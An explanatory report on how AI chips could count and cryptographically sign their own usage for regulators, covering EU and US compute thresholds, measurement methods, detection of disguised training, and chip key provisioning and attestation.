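# Trusted reporting of AI chip usage to regulators: measurement, signing keys and missing reports

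## Why regulators want usage reports they can check

Trusted usage reporting is a proposed way for a government to learn how much work AI chips have done without relying on the word of the company that runs them. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) used in large data centres. Each chip would count its own operations and sign the count with a secret key that the company cannot copy. The signed count, called a usage report, would go to a regulator. No government appears to collect such reports today. The closest system in operation covers only a chip's identity and location.

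Regulators want usage reports they can check because several rules in recent AI law depend on how much computation, or "compute", a company used to train a model, and the company supplies that figure itself. The rules use compute because it is a single number that roughly indicates what the model can do. It is measured in floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part.

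### The laws and their figures

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so counts as a model with systemic risk, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. This status brings extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the company that provides the model must itself notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and must include the information that demonstrates it. The technical documentation required under Annex XI of the Act must also state the computation used and the training time. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it may designate the model on its own initiative, but the article does not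 specify how it would learn of one, apart from alerts by a scientific panel.

How a provider should arrive at its figure is the subject of an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). One of the two approaches it describes starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips reached. In one of the annex's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. On the same assumptions, 10,000 such chips would pass the Act's threshold after a little over 23 days. The other approach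 calculates compute from the model's design instead of the hardware. For many large language models, it multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from) and then by six.

Anyone can look up H in a data sheet, but N, L and U come from the provider's own logs, as do the inputs to the second approach. The European Commission (2025) lets providers use any method if, in their own "best judgement", the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. The margin is sensible because a provider may have to estimate before training ends. But a company could report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith, stay within the tolerance, and have used 1.04 × 10^25. The annex does not require a signed record from the chips.

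A record of chip usage would differ from the legal figure, which depends on what the compute was used for. The guidelines tell providers to include compute spent on generating private synthetic training data, even data they later discarded, and allow them to leave out model evaluations, failed experiments and certain repeated calculations that save memory. A chip runs all of these operations in the same way, so a reliable count would give an upper limit on the compute a given set of chips could have contributed to a model. Somebody would still have to sort the operations by purpose.

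Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to press a provider for more by requesting information, carrying out evaluations and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Commission may demand for an evaluation, including source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The list does not mention records of past chip use. It is open-ended, so the Commission could perhaps ask for them, but it would receive only the provider's own logs.

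In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government any system trained with more than 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, and states have since begun to legislate. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A "large frontier developer" is one that passes this threshold and has yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

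The duties that follow have little to do with measuring compute. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists publishing governance frameworks, issuing transparency reports, reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and aligns some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. New York also requires a disclosure statement to its Department of Financial Services. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and, where relevant, ownership. None of the duties in these summaries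 requires evidence from hardware.

A wider survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), reached much the same result. It covered the EU, US federal rules (but not the two state laws) and the United Kingdom, where a government institute evaluates models by agreement with their developers. All three relied on companies to report their own compute figures, and none had an independent technical means of checking that a figure was accurate or that a company had disclosed all the relevant training runs. The complaint is that a regulator who received a false figure would have no technical way of finding out, and it holds even if no company has lied.

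### Cloud providers as reporters

Many AI developers rent their chips from firms that already keep their own records for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these firms act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state, somewhat as banks do when they keep records and verify identities under anti-money-laundering rules.

A cloud provider knows how many chips of each type a customer had, and for how long. Heim and colleagues argued that this information, together with basic technical data on how the hardware is running, is probably enough to estimate the compute a job consumed and to tell a large training run from the everyday use of a finished model, without access to the customer's code or data. Finer details, such as which data went into the training, can't be determined without that access. Ansari classes billing records as usable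 now, and cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Those results hold for customers who cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on workloads that a customer has disguised.

Executive Order 14110 had begun to use this channel by requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the records to domestic customers. Even then, each provider would see only its own machines, so a customer could split a training run among several providers. Chips that a company keeps on its own premises also generate no bill.

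A billing record deserves some trust because the customer will dispute an invoice that is too high and the provider does not want to send one that is too low. This reason for trust disappears when the customer and provider are the same firm, and it weakens when they are close partners. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place at or with the largest cloud and data-centre companies, and gave OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google as examples. They argued that an AI company should not escape the rules by labelling its usage internal. But even if internal usage had to be reported, the regulator would still be reading records written by the company under examination.

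### Four parties and what they want

A chip that signs its own usage count would give the regulator a record from a different source. Whether that record deserves more trust depends on four parties.

The operator is whoever physically controls the chips and runs them, whether that is their owner, a cloud provider or an AI developer. It wants to keep its code, data and business plans private and its machines running. If the rules are burdensome, it may also want its total usage to look small. But an honest operator can benefit from being believed, particularly by its rivals. O'Gara and colleagues point out that companies have a reason to break rules when they suspect one another of doing so, and that assurances each can verify would reduce this pressure.

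The maker designs the chip and normally also certifies its keys and signs its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip and may read its counters. The maker wants to sell chips, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest two reasons it might welcome monitoring. Monitoring could catch customers who use cheap gaming processors for data-centre work against the terms of sale, and it might persuade governments to restrict exports less. They add that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing any restriction.

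The regulator wants a correct and complete total of AI chip usage. The verifier is the party or server that checks the evidence, and may be part of the regulator or a separate body. It needs evidence it can test by calculation, without sending people into every data centre.

These wishes conflict over privacy. A count of operations reveals less than a log of what the chip was computing, which is one reason the scheme appeals to operators. However, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that hardware monitoring could be used for unreasonable surveillance of people who use such chips for legitimate purposes.

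### Keys, signatures and certificates

The scheme uses a few standard cryptographic tools, and an example with one chip is enough to introduce them. Suppose an H100 with serial number 4471 runs for a week at half its peak speed. It carries out about 3.0 × 10^20 operations, and its report reads "chip 4471, week 12, 3.0 × 10^20 operations".

The chip holds a private key, which is a very long secret number. The public key is a second number calculated from the private key, and anyone may have it. Working back from the public key to the private key would take an impractical amount of computing. To sign the report, the chip runs a calculation on the text and the private key. The result is the digital signature, which is sent with the report. The verifier then runs a matching calculation on the text, the signature and the public key. This check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed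 exactly that text, so it fails if the operator changes 3.0 to 2.0 before the report reaches the verifier.

A valid signature shows the verifier only that the holder of some private key signed the report. An operator could generate a key pair on a laptop, sign any report it liked, and present the laptop's public key as that of chip 4471. The remedy is a certificate, a short statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip, signed by a certificate authority that the verifier already trusts. For AI chips, this authority is normally the chip's maker.

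A genuine chip might still be running firmware that has been altered to undercount. Attestation is signed evidence from a device about its identity and the software it runs. Chip 4471 could compute a short fingerprint of its firmware and sign it along with the report, and the verifier would compare it with the fingerprint of the maker's approved version. The counting and signing might also happen in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor designed to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator. If the protection holds, an operator with full control of the rest of the server can't read the key or edit the count.

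### Forging and suppression

An operator can deceive the regulator by forgery, which means getting the regulator to accept a false report as genuine, or by suppression, which means withholding genuine reports so that total usage looks smaller.

If the private key stays secret and the certificate is sound, signatures prevent the operator from inventing or altering a chip's reports. They don't show that a number was correct when the chip signed it, so the counter and the firmware must also be trustworthy.

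Signatures do nothing directly against suppression, because the reports that do arrive are all genuine. Suppose an operator trains a model on 10,000 chips like number 4471 for four weeks. The chips produce 40,000 weekly reports, which add up to about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, above the European line. The operator deletes the reports from 2,000 chips, which it can do without breaking any cryptography or opening a chip, and sends the regulator the other 32,000. Every signature on those reports is valid, but they add up to about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the line.

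Deleting a file is also far easier than extracting a key from a chip, and if a rule applies only above a usage threshold, a dishonest operator would want to report a smaller total. To notice the missing 8,000 reports, the regulator has to know that the other 2,000 chips exist and that this operator has them. The signatures help only indirectly. Each report identifies its chip, so a regulator with a complete list of chips could work out which ones had stopped reporting. It would not yet know why, because a chip that is broken, switched off or being moved between data centres also sends no reports.

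## Measuring what an AI chip has done

The weekly figure for chip 4471 was calculated from an assumed speed. A report that a regulator could rely on would need a reading from the hardware instead. Several such readings exist, but most measure something other than arithmetic, and all pass through other hardware or software before they are signed.

### What a meter can read

Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating how much computation a customer used. A theoretical estimate works like the hardware formula in the European guidelines and needs only billing data. An empirical estimate starts from measurements of the hardware at work, which can include five kinds of reading. For example, one could multiply the share of time that each chip's cores were busy by the chip's peak speed, then add up the results for all the chips.

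| Reading | How it contributes to a total | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | Add the counts from all the chips | The purpose of the work |
| Active hours | Multiply by peak speed and utilisation | Number format, and time spent waiting |
| Memory traffic | Multiply the bytes moved by the operations a program does per byte | Differences between programs, some of which reuse data far more than others |
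| Link traffic | Shows which chips worked on the same job, and so which counts to add | How much arithmetic each chip did |
| Power | Convert energy into operations, using tests on the same type of chip | Number format and purpose |

The number format alone can change the operation count by a factor of two. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, which are common in training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a peak of 1,980 trillion for 8-bit integers. An hour at full speed is therefore 3.6 × 10^18 operations in the first format and 7.1 × 10^18 in the second, and recording only hours doesn't show which count is correct. A strict count of floating-point operations would omit the integer operations.

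A meter that counted every instruction as one operation would miss most of an AI chip's work. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is matrix multiplication. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, cite analyses in which it made up over 90% of a large language model's floating-point operations. Modern GPUs multiply matrices on special units called tensor cores, where a single instruction sets off many multiplications.

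Counting hours overstates how much computing a chip has done, because it includes time when the chip is switched on and reserved but waiting for data. Power readings are better at showing idle time, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. But Heim and colleagues note that power does not rise in proportion to performance, so converting power readings into operations requires calibrating each device.

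### From chip-days to 10^26 operations

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 chips, and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak. In a day, one chip does

4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations.

Dividing 10^26, the threshold in California's law, by this figure gives about 2.9 million chip-days. The 10,000 chips reach that threshold in 289 days and the European threshold of 10^25 in 29 days.

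The estimate depends heavily on the assumed sustained rate. In an example from Heim and colleagues, a customer needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. That is 5.4 million chip-days, which implies about 2.1 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, roughly half the rate above. A regulator who knew only that an operator had used 2.9 million chip-days would estimate 10^26 operations at the higher rate and 5.4 × 10^25 at the lower. Counting operations on the chips would remove this uncertainty.

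Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. If a customer split a training run among several providers in turn, each provider could tell from the rate that the customer was computing fast enough to reach the threshold over the whole run.

### Telling training from use

If the same 10,000 chips spent 289 days answering users' questions, their counters would again show 10^26 operations. The legal thresholds concern training, so the regulator has to know which kind of work the chips did. Workload classification means inferring this from readings such as power and memory use.

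The best-known result is the 95% accuracy that Ansari cites for recognising AI training. It comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* by Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), who tested the narrower task of identifying which type of model a job involved. They took 3,430 hand-labelled deep-learning jobs from a supercomputer at MIT and trained standard classifiers on the GPUs' utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. The best classifiers named the type of model correctly at least 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the earlier method. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), which set the task, describes the labelled data as AI training jobs, so the classifiers never had to distinguish training from everyday use of a model or from a climate simulation. The experiment also didn't include any attempts to disguise a job.

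Heim and colleagues also objected that even a 5% error rate may be too high when an error can mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In June 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported a direct test of whether disguised training can be detected. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work on nine Nvidia GPU models. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips already supply, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, a regulator watching 10,000 chips running only inference would see about 300 false alarms at each check.

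Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on them. In the first round, a classifier trained only on undisguised work caught between 6% and 96% of the training, depending on the disguise. After the classifier was retrained on other disguises, detection averaged 95.2% on ones it had not seen. But detection fell to between 43% and 87% on new disguises made by an evader who had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier.

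One reason training is hard to disguise is that it uses more energy than processing the same text. It takes about three times as much arithmetic, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the model. In the experiments, training spread over several GPUs was easier to detect than training on one, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%. That is encouraging for regulators, who care about large runs, but the largest machine tested had eight GPUs, and a run near the legal thresholds uses thousands.

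All of these rates assume that the nine readings are true. On present chips, the operator's own software collects them.

### Performance counters already on the chip

A performance counter is a hardware register that counts how often a certain event occurs on the chip. According to Ansari, an H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic on the chip's links. Engineers normally use them to find out why a program runs slowly.

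Several programs handle a reading before it is signed. The chip's firmware reads the register. The driver, a program on the server's main processor, requests the value from the firmware and gives it to a monitoring program, which signs it or passes it to something that can. The chip's maker writes and signs the firmware, so the operator can't easily change how the register is read. But the operator controls the server, known as the host, and everything that runs on it, and could lower the number or substitute an old reading before it is signed.

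Monfared and colleagues write that a "privileged host", one with full administrative control, can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. They make this claim in their introduction and do not test it, but it fits with what others conclude from the counters' design. Ansari considers adapted performance counters the weakest of three kinds of on-chip meter against a dishonest operator, because firmware interfaces expose them and they were designed for debugging.

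The obvious fix is to move the signer closer to the counter. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements for this. The operator must be unable to tamper with the path between the counters and the monitor. A key held in hardware must sign the readings together with a fresh random number, so that the operator can't replay old ones. The monitoring software must also prove at start-up that it is the genuine version.

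AI chips may already contain some of the hardware for this. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which power a component with access to everything on the chip. The maker could program one of them to read a counter and sign the value before it left the chip, so the host would receive only a signed number. The maker could still change what the chip counts through a firmware update, and a government that distrusted the maker or the maker's home country would object to that.

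Detailed measurement can also slow the chip's work. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier monitoring system that read detailed counters through Nvidia's debugging tool and made the work run 13 to 54 times slower. Their own nine readings add almost no overhead, but none of them counts operations. The closest is GPU utilisation, which measures how much of the time some program was running on the chip. It can be 100% while most of the arithmetic units are idle.

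A chipmaker could also add a purpose-built counter. In one design Ansari describes, up to 10,000 small blocks spread across the chip would each count down an allowance of authorised use. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The obstacle is evidently time rather than chip space. Ansari classes on-chip metering as needing research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take about four more years before enough of the new chips were in use.

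### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne describe a system called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) that relies less on the AI chip's maker. A small second processor, the guarantee processor, shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, monitors the chip's work and signs statements about it. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the chip, a position that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. The counting and signing happen inside the enclosure, so the operator handles only the finished statement.

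Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could get its count from the AI chip's own performance counters, the programs that the host sends to the chip, or the chip's power draw. Using the counters means trusting the chip's maker again, while using the programs means trusting the chip to run them as written. As a check, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have 192 computing units, repeating all the work of one unit would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

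The measuring device's position also affects how much computing power is needed to protect its data. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs and 128 with the rest of the server and the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic, so that nobody outside the enclosure could read or change it, would use about 11% of the chip's computing power for the memory traffic, 3% for the traffic with neighbouring GPUs and 0.5% for the rest. They therefore favour the network card, which firms could replace on existing machines. A network card can measure traffic between servers, though it may miss what happens inside one. The module that manages the server would be even easier to replace, but it is off the main data path, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings.

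With the guarantee processor on the data path, an operator would have to break into the enclosure or find a flaw in the software to change the count. The processor's manufacturer could deliberately build in a fault, so Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design, or installing processors from three manufacturers and using the majority result. Anyone with the right to update the software could also change the count, so Petrie and Aarne would have the processor accept an update only if a set number of parties had signed it, such as three out of five.

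This design also deals with a problem that a meter on a single chip can't solve, which is how to total the work behind one model without counting any of it twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, making 5,000. The true figure is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne would have each chip keep a log with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed to its data. When a message arrives with the sender's log attached, the receiver updates each entry by the rule

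f(s) = max(own f(s), sender's f(s)),

where f(s) is the number of operations by chip s. The total is the sum of the entries. In the example, A's log would show 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little beside the gigabytes that these chips exchange.

The resulting figure is tied to a piece of output, such as a trained model, so it comes closer to the legal figure than a chip's total does. But the log can miss work on a chip that never passed anything on, such as a failed attempt to generate synthetic data, which the European guidelines count. An operator could also bring in the results of an earlier training run as if they were new outside data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of outside data, or impose a delay before the chips could use it. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run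 and a three-month delay, an operator who restarted ten times to reach 10^27 would need at least 30 months.

Nobody has built the whole system. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. They estimate that a version built into the AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the maker starts work to when the new chips displace the old ones in frontier development. Ansari points out that routing everything through one processor creates a single point of failure, and that no published work has addressed how much this routing would slow the chip.

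### Equipment outside the chip

A verifier can also measure electricity use with its own meter, as data centres already do. A large training run uses a lot of power for a long time, but so does a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms about training.

Measuring a chip's power use in finer detail makes it easier to identify the kind of work the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

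They then tried four ways of disguising training, each of which cut the training speed by between 28% and 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. An additional rule raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weaker evidence that the method would catch disguises nobody has tried.

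The signal runs from the cable through the probe to the verifier's own recording equipment, without passing through the operator's software, and that equipment could sign the result. But the operator has physical access to the probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp accept that it would need protection against tampering and that the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. They tested only one GPU, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on other chips.

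Their probe could not replace a counter because it responds to changes in current but not to a steady flow. It can help to show what kind of work a chip did, but not how much energy the chip used. A different power meter could measure that energy as a rough check on the counters. An operator that falsified the counters would then have to keep them consistent with electricity readings it did not control. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar check on a small scale, comparing a desktop GPU's own power readings with those of a smart plug over 49 kinds of work.

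### Timing a chip's answers

In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues published a method meant to show a verifier whether a GPU is busy, without trusting the GPU or its host. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with other work. Each puzzle includes a random element so that the operator can't prepare answers in advance, and the verifier averages the times over many rounds.

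Researchers built three puzzles to load different parts of the chip. The first is a trial-and-error search for an input whose scrambled output falls below a target. The second is a long chain of squarings, each needing the result of the one before. The third consists of large matrix multiplications, which occupy the tensor cores. The researchers timed each puzzle on an otherwise idle GPU, and again while it was running one of several language models.

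| Puzzle | GPU | Average time alone | Average time beside a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | Nvidia T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 to 51.6 s |
| Chain of squarings | Nvidia T4 | 5.1 s | 6.0 to 9.3 s |
| Matrix multiplication | Nvidia H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 to 4.7 s |

The slowdowns are clear, but they do not show how much other work the chip is doing. The language model that used the most memory, 12 gigabytes, slowed the chain of squarings the least, probably because the two relied on different parts of the chip. Solving times for the trial-and-error puzzle also depend on luck. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the verifier needs many answers to draw a conclusion.

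In a fourth test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, sends a query that the chip can answer quickly only if the data is still there. When Monfared and colleagues moved the data to the server's main memory, the response took over 350 milliseconds longer. A 48-gigabyte language model did not fit beside the test data in the chip's 96 gigabytes, so the verifier could detect the model from the delay.

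The first three puzzles run continuously, so they use power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test uses almost no extra power, but it takes up more than half of the chip's memory, which few operators would give up willingly.

The experiments are preliminary evidence about training. The competing work was always inference, and Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for deciding that a chip was busy and gave no error rates. They describe the measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs. None of the tests produces an operation count that could go into a usage report.

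The verifier also needs to know which chip is solving the puzzles. To stop an operator from passing them to other hardware, Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic. It identifies the model of GPU but not the individual chip, and they accept that the operator could use another GPU of the same model. An operator could therefore use an idle H100 to solve puzzles meant for a busy one. To tell the two apart, the verifier needs something that only one of them has, such as a private key.

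## Creating and certifying a chip's signing key

A foundry prints every chip of a given model from the same masks, so the chips start out with identical circuits and no private key. Somebody then has to give each chip a private key, a secret number that no other chip has, and certify it in a way that outsiders will accept. This work, known as key provisioning, happens mostly before the maker sells the chip, when the operator has little chance to interfere. But the regulator can't watch it either, and has to trust the maker and its suppliers.

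### From random number to certificate

*A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) describes the usual sequence. A random number generator produces the private key, and the public key is computed from it. A certificate authority signs the public key, and the factory writes the resulting certificate into memory that nobody can rewrite. The private key stays in a protected part of the chip, which can sign with it but should never release it.

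Everything depends on the random number. Under AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each server processor has a private key of 384 bits, which is a number of up to 116 decimal digits. Two chips will practically never draw the same one if the generator is unpredictable. Hardware generators get their unpredictability from physical noise, such as the irregular timing of a loop of logic gates. Suppose a fault left a generator with only 2^32 possible outputs, about 4.3 billion. With N possible outputs and n chips, the expected number of pairs that share a key is roughly

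n² / 2N,

which comes to about 116 pairs for a million chips. Worse, anyone could calculate all 4.3 billion keys on an ordinary computer and find each chip's private key by comparing public keys. The maker or the regulator can catch a fault this large by searching the list of public keys for duplicates.

The chip must also retain its secret when the power is off. Makers commonly store it in fuses, microscopic links that each hold one bit and that factory equipment can burn only once. A few hundred fuses are enough, because the chip can recalculate its key pair from a 256-bit secret each time it starts.

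During testing, a machine connects to each new chip, checks that it works, reads its public key and serial number, and sends both to the maker's certificate authority to request a certificate. The chip can sign this request, but the signature doesn't prove that the private key is inside a chip rather than on a laptop, so the authority relies on the factory to confirm that.

The authority's keys need more protection than any chip's. *Building Touch-Less Trust in IoT Devices* (2024) recommends keeping the root key in a hardware security module, a hardened device that signs with a key without releasing it, and using an intermediate key certified by the root key for everyday signing. A verifier then checks the chain of signatures from the chip's certificate up to the root.

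Before the chip ships, the factory should close the chip's debug interface, because someone could use an open one to change or add keys, as *RTFM* (2024) warns. The maker then records the chip's serial number, public key and buyer in a registry. A regulator's registry would also list the site where the owner says it keeps the chip.

A certificate can't replace this registry, because it shows only that a key belongs to some genuine chip. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) describes how a machine that would fail a check can forward the verifier's challenge to a second device that would pass, then return that device's answer. The signature is valid but comes from the wrong machine. According to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) by the Trusted Computing Group, which publishes attestation standards, serial-number checks already give cloud customers assurance that their work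 is running on the machine they were promised. But those customers depend on the cloud operator to report correctly which machine that should be, so a regulator that doubts the operator would need its own record of serial numbers.

### A secret from the chip's own irregularities

A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives the secret from random manufacturing differences, so the factory doesn't have to write one in. A common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, tiny differences between each cell's transistors determine whether it settles at 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip.

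Some cells' values change with temperature or age, and a private key with one wrong bit is useless, so designers add error correction. In a simple version, chip 4471 uses fifteen cells for each bit of its secret. On its first start in the factory, it takes the value of one cell as the secret bit and records which of the other fourteen differ from it. On later starts, it flips the values of the recorded cells, which should give fifteen copies of the same bit, and uses the majority value.

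If each cell misreads 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only when eight or more misread at once, a probability of about 1.8 × 10^-7. A 256-bit secret would then come out wrong about once in 21,000 starts. The note can sit in unprotected memory because it shows which cells differ from the chosen one, but not whether that cell was 0 or 1. The note is safe to expose only if each cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

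"Unclonable" means nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same pattern, but anyone who can read the pattern can still copy the bits. If the factory's test machine can read the bits when the chip first starts, the factory can keep a copy.

Some chips already on the market have PUFs, including some of NXP's microcontrollers and AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ chips. But a chip with a PUF may still receive its secrets from outside. Chip Security Notes' *Intel SGX*, a set of anonymous notes in Chinese, describes a scheme in which an Intel processor encrypts a key from its PUF and sends it to Intel's key server. The server uses this key to encrypt the secrets that the factory then writes into the processor's fuses. If the notes are right, the PUF only protects secrets that Intel has supplied, and Intel has also held the PUF key.

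*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a related method that needs no key from the maker. A program times a GPU's memory precisely enough to distinguish individual cards, and the timings serve as the card's identity. They might distinguish the idle H100 from the busy one, which the fingerprint of Monfared and colleagues could not. But the timings are not secret, so a chip could not use them to sign a count.

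### Who could keep a copy

A chip that generates its own private key needs to export only the matching public key, so no copy of the private key exists elsewhere unless the chip's design or firmware leaks it. Alternatively, a security module can generate the key and the factory can write it into the chip (called injection), but copies could then remain in the module, its backups, the test machine or the network between them.

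Makers have practical reasons to inject keys. A dedicated generator may be better than a small one on a new chip, and preparing keys in advance saves time on expensive test machines. Intel's *If You Choose iKGF as Your Issuer* describes an older product for which the issuer creates the devices' private keys and the lists for revoking them.

An operator would normally need help from the maker or the factory to get a copy of a chip's key. That safeguard is weaker when the operator is also the maker, and the Trusted Computing Group observes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips.

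### A new key for each firmware version

A chip that signed everything with its original key would have trouble recovering from a firmware bug. If version 7 of the firmware leaked the key, the maker could fix the bug in version 8, but a thief who already had the key could keep signing with it, and nobody could tell the thief's signatures from the chip's.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, solves this by deriving a fresh secret for each version. When the chip starts, a small piece of code that nobody can change calculates

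S = F(U, H(firmware)),

where U is the fused secret, H(firmware) is a short fingerprint of the firmware about to run, and F is a one-way function that mixes them. The code then locks U away until the next restart and gives the firmware only S, from which the chip calculates a signing key pair. Each later layer of software can get its own secret from S in the same way.

In the example, the leak gives the thief the secret for version 7. After the update, the chip calculates a new secret for version 8. The thief can't work out the new secret from the old one, and the regulator stops accepting keys from version 7. Firmware altered to undercount would also produce a different key, which wouldn't match the certificate for any approved version.

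If U itself leaks, new firmware doesn't help. *T-Edge* (2024) points out that a maker can't replace a secret stored in fuses unless it has left spare fuses. With battery-backed memory, the maker could erase the old secret and write a new one, perhaps remotely.

Changing the key with every update means somebody has to certify each new key after the chip has left the factory.

### How Nvidia, Intel and AMD certify their keys

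The three companies' systems protect data and attest to firmware. They don't sign usage counts, but they show how chipmakers already create and certify keys for very large numbers of chips.

| | Nvidia H100 | Intel SGX processors | AMD SEV-SNP processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in the fuses | Device Identity Key | Root Provisioning Key and Root Seal Key | Chip Endorsement Key |
| Key that changes with the firmware | Attestation Key | Provisioning Certification Key | Versioned Chip Endorsement Key |
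| Who certifies the changing key | The chip, with its Device Identity Key | Intel | AMD |

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a chain of five certificates for Nvidia's H100. The chain runs from Nvidia's root certificate to one for the chip model, then to one for the provisioning authority, which signs the individual chip's certificate. The chip derives its Attestation Key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as DICE prescribes, and signs that key's certificate with its Device Identity Key. Nvidia therefore doesn't need a copy of any chip's private key when the firmware changes.

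Nvidia might have a copy of the H100's private signing key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes this Device Identity Key as burned into fuses during manufacture, which leaves open whether the chip or Nvidia's equipment generated it. Much of the design is secret, and the researchers found that Nvidia's talks and patents are inconsistent about which of the chip's internal processors carries out attestation.

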